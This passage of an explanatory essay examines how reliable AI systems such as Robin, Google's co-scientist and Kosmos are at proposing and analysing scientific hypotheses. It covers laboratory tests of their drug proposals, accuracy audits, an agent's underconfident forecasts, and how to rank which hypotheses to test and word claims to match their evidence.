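Swanson's chain could still have failed, since thinner blood might not prevent attacks. DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah tested fish oil in a double-blind trial with 32 patients, published in 1989. Fish oil delayed attacks in the cold for patients with primary Raynaud's, which has no underlying disease, but not for those whose Raynaud's came with another illness. The trial supported the link for some patients, though 32 people are too few to settle it.

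Finding such a link among the alternatives is hard. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that ranked everything connected with Raynaud's in the medical literature. Fish oil came 1,025th by the number of shared connections and 1,512th by a statistical measure of association. A laboratory that worked down the first list would have tested 1,024 other candidates before fish oil. Swanson hadn't used that kind of search, so this isn't a fair test of his method.

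### AI proposals in the laboratory

AI systems now search the literature for links of this kind, and laboratories have tested some of their proposals. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of language-model agents of the same name from the research organisation FutureHouse. The researchers asked Robin for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers, proposed ten mechanisms and chose to target the one by which cells at the back of the eye take up and clear away debris. It then suggested 30 existing drugs that might speed up this process.

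The researchers gave the top five candidates to cultured retinal cells and measured how many fluorescent beads the cells took in. The compound Y-27632 increased the uptake. Robin analysed the results and suggested more drugs, and the researchers tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

The researchers added the drug and the uptake rose, which is good evidence of a causal link. The size of the effect is less clear, because the increase was 7.5-fold in Robin's analysis but 1.75-fold in a human analysis reported in the same preprint.

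The preprint described ripasudil as "a novel treatment", but the experiment didn't test whether the drug protects anyone's sight. The heart drugs also worked on the step that researchers measured, suppressing extra beats, but they increased deaths.

The idea's novelty is also debatable. Ghareeb and colleagues write that nobody had proposed ripasudil for the dry form of the disease. But others had suggested drugs of its type for the wet form, and one paper in Robin's search had already shown that Y-27632 helped sluggish human retinal cells. In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Ghareeb explains that the two forms begin with similar changes but later diverge substantially. A drug for one is therefore neither an obvious nor a surprising choice for the other.

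The second case includes a failure. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked Google's AI co-scientist how changes in gene regulation might contribute to liver scarring. It suggested blocking HDACs, DNMT1 or BRD4, any of three types of protein. For comparison, Gary Peltz, one of the researchers, chose two other targets from the literature.

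They tested drugs against all five targets on organoids, small pieces of liver tissue grown from stem cells, after adding a protein that causes scarring. Vorinostat, a cancer drug that blocks HDACs, reduced scarring without poisoning the cells, and so did three drugs that block BRD4. The DNMT1 drug didn't reduce scarring and was toxic, and neither of Peltz's choices worked.

Two successes out of three for the AI and none out of two for the scientist is a weak basis for comparing them. If two of the five targets work, randomly assigning three of the five to the AI would give it both working targets 30% of the time. The AI also had human help. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* reports that experts selected the three hypotheses from those the AI had ranked highest.

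Guan and colleagues state that nobody had considered vorinostat as a treatment for liver fibrosis, but they also cite experiments in which it reduced fibrosis in rodents. A 2021 study, described in *Histone Deacetylase (HDAC) Inhibitors as a Novel Therapeutic Option*, found that vorinostat lowered the activity of scarring genes in human liver cells. BRD4 was even better known. The full title of the 2016 review *Targeting Mechanotransduction at the Transcriptional Level* names it as a target for reversing liver fibrosis. The 2017 review *BRD4 inhibition for the treatment of pathological organ fibrosis* describes earlier experiments with JQ1, one of the three BRD4 drugs in the organoid test.

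Such earlier work makes it more likely that the links are real, but it also means the AI discovered less. The system may still have been useful for picking a neglected drug out of a large literature.

### Good analysis and weaker conclusions

Researchers who receive an AI system's report have to decide which parts to trust. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) evaluated Kosmos, a system that spends up to 12 hours analysing a dataset, searching the literature and writing reports. They had scientists check 102 statements from three reports without seeing Kosmos's code or citations.

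| Type of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% |
| Literature review | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% |
| All | 79.4% |

These percentages imply that only 19 of the statements were interpretations and 11 of those were accurate. With so few, the true accuracy rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to four fifths. Many of the researchers also worked for Edison Scientific, the company that makes Kosmos. Newer systems may do better.

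Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos interprets results poorly because it confuses statistical significance with scientific value. The evaluators also found that it tends to make claims that are too strong. Other agents make similar mistakes. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) lists 45 patterns of failure, including mistaking flaws in the data or method for insights and drawing conclusions that the methods can't support.

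An investor could therefore accept an agent's figures after a few spot checks but should work out the causal conclusion separately. The figures still need those checks because a typical Kosmos "discovery" contains 25 claims, and if 79.4% of them are accurate, about five are wrong.

Agents can also draw conclusions that are too weak for their evidence. FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes forecasts by an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. In October 2025, the agent had to estimate the chance that more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's mayoral election. The primary had drawn 1.1 million voters, and general elections had historically drawn 1.22 times as many as primaries. The agent multiplied the two to get 1.34 million. It called the ratio "unstable across cycles" and put the probability at 25%, but more than 2 million people voted.

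The agent was right that the ratio was uncertain, and 1.34 million is only just above 1.3 million. But uncertainty in both directions would justify a probability slightly above 50%, not 25%. Someone with a threshold of 29% who read only the final number would have made the wrong decision.

In another case, the agent correctly described how the UN Security Council might adopt a ceasefire resolution without an American veto, but gave it an 8% chance. The council adopted one that way in November. The agent also saw that escalation between the United States and Venezuela could create pressure for talks, but gave confirmed direct contact by the end of the year a 10% chance. President Trump called Nicolás Maduro on November 21. These two cases are weaker evidence of underconfidence, because an agent can describe how an event could happen and still reasonably think it unlikely.

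FutureSearch found the examples in an audit of 130 of the agent's worst forecasts, so they don't show how common the problem is. One example was an error in the other direction. The agent gave an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would lose at least 8% of its value by the end of the year, but it lost about 5%. The investor therefore shouldn't raise every cautious estimate. It is better to work out the probability implied by the agent's own figures and ask the agent to explain any large difference from its forecast.

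### Choosing what to test

Models can produce possible links much faster than anyone can test them. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists about how AI had affected their work. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

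A longer backlog isn't necessarily better. Codreanu told Gamble (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026) that the study hadn't examined the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspected many were worth considering. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), validating the coming wave of AI-generated ideas is the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

When there isn't enough money to test every claim, starting with the most probable one can be a mistake. The table applies the earlier calculation to three claims. The investor loses 40 units by acting on any one of them if it is false, and each test has 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate.

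| Claim | Probability | Gain if real | Most the test is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A modest improvement | 20% | 20 | 1.6 |
| Late payment lowers sales | 8.5% | 100 | 5.0 |
| A long shot | 3% | 400 | 7.7 |

The least probable claim is the most valuable to test because its gain is so large. But this ranking depends on accurate estimates of the gains, and models can overestimate gains as easily as they can produce causal explanations. If the least probable claim would gain 200 units instead of 400, its test would be worth only 2.9, and late payment should be tested first. The ranking should also account for the cost of each test. A budget of 10 units is better spent on five tests that each cost 2 and are worth 5 than on one test that costs 10 and is worth 7.7.

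A model's score for each hypothesis won't help the investor decide whether to act on it, since such scores barely matched scientists' ratings. It would be more useful to ask the model for the cheapest test of each claim that could lead the investor to abandon it.

Gamble reports that about half of the scientists surveyed said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. Safe projects succeed more often, but a laboratory that ran only those would never have tried fish oil for Raynaud's.

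### Wording a link at each level of support

A reader can apply the threshold only if the wording shows how strong the evidence is. A good sentence about a link gives the observation, the cases it covers, the probability that the causal claim is true, and the main remaining doubt. Without a number, "probably" could mean 55% to one reader and 90% to another, and a threshold might lie between them.

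| Support | Probability | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| An idea with an explanation | 3–5% | "Late payment might lower sales if suppliers hold back stock. This is untested, and most ideas like it fail." |
| An association, after seven checks | 8.5% | "Late payers on this list sold less the next year. Weak demand could explain this equally well." |
| A significant result from an open-ended search | 14% | "One of many possible analyses linked late payment to lower sales. It needs a test planned in advance." |
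| A passed test, planned in advance | 60% | "Sales rose more at retailers that a law forced to pay sooner. Late payment probably lowers sales, though something else may have favoured larger retailers." |
| The same result after several unrelated changes in the law | Over 95% | "Late payment lowers sales at retailers like these." |
| A failed test, planned in advance | 2% | "A test with an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point effect found none. An effect that large is unlikely." |

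Published claims are often worded more strongly than their evidence supports. Google DeepMind (2026) wrote that vorinostat "blocked 91% of a damage response that can drive liver scarring". The 91% in Guan and colleagues' paper refers to changes in how cells package their DNA, measured in organoids. A more accurate version would be: "In liver tissue grown in the laboratory, vorinostat reduced scarring and prevented most of the changes in DNA packaging that came with it. Its effect on patients with liver fibrosis is unknown."

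Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, tested three of Kosmos's claims about radiation biology and classified one as well supported, one as uncertain and one as false. They compared the genes Kosmos had named with thousands of randomly chosen genes, a simple way to see how impressive a correlation is.

The supported claim was that the activity of the gene CDO1 predicts how strongly breast cancer cells switch on certain other genes after radiation. The correlation across 16 cell lines was 0.70, and only 0.39% of random genes did as well. But at that rate, about 78 of 20,000 genes would do as well, and Kosmos may have picked CDO1 because it stood out in the same data that Nusrat and Nusrat used. Kosmos had proposed that CDO1 regulates the response, which is a causal claim. The evidence supports only the claim that CDO1 activity predicted the response in these 16 cell lines. New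 cell lines should be tested next.

The uncertain claim was that the activity of 12 genes predicts whether prostate cancer will return after treatment. These genes ranked patients by risk better than 98% of random gene sets did, but 37% of the random sets separated high-risk from low-risk patients at least as widely. The wording of the claim should reflect both results: "The 12 genes have some predictive value, but they may reflect a general signal that many other genes share."

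The third Kosmos claim was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that helps to prevent cancer. The correlation was −0.40, opposite to the predicted direction, and 76% of random gene sets had a correlation at least as strong. Nusrat and Nusrat called the claim refuted, but they had complete data for only four cell lines. A safer conclusion would be that these cell lines did not support the link but were too few to rule it out.
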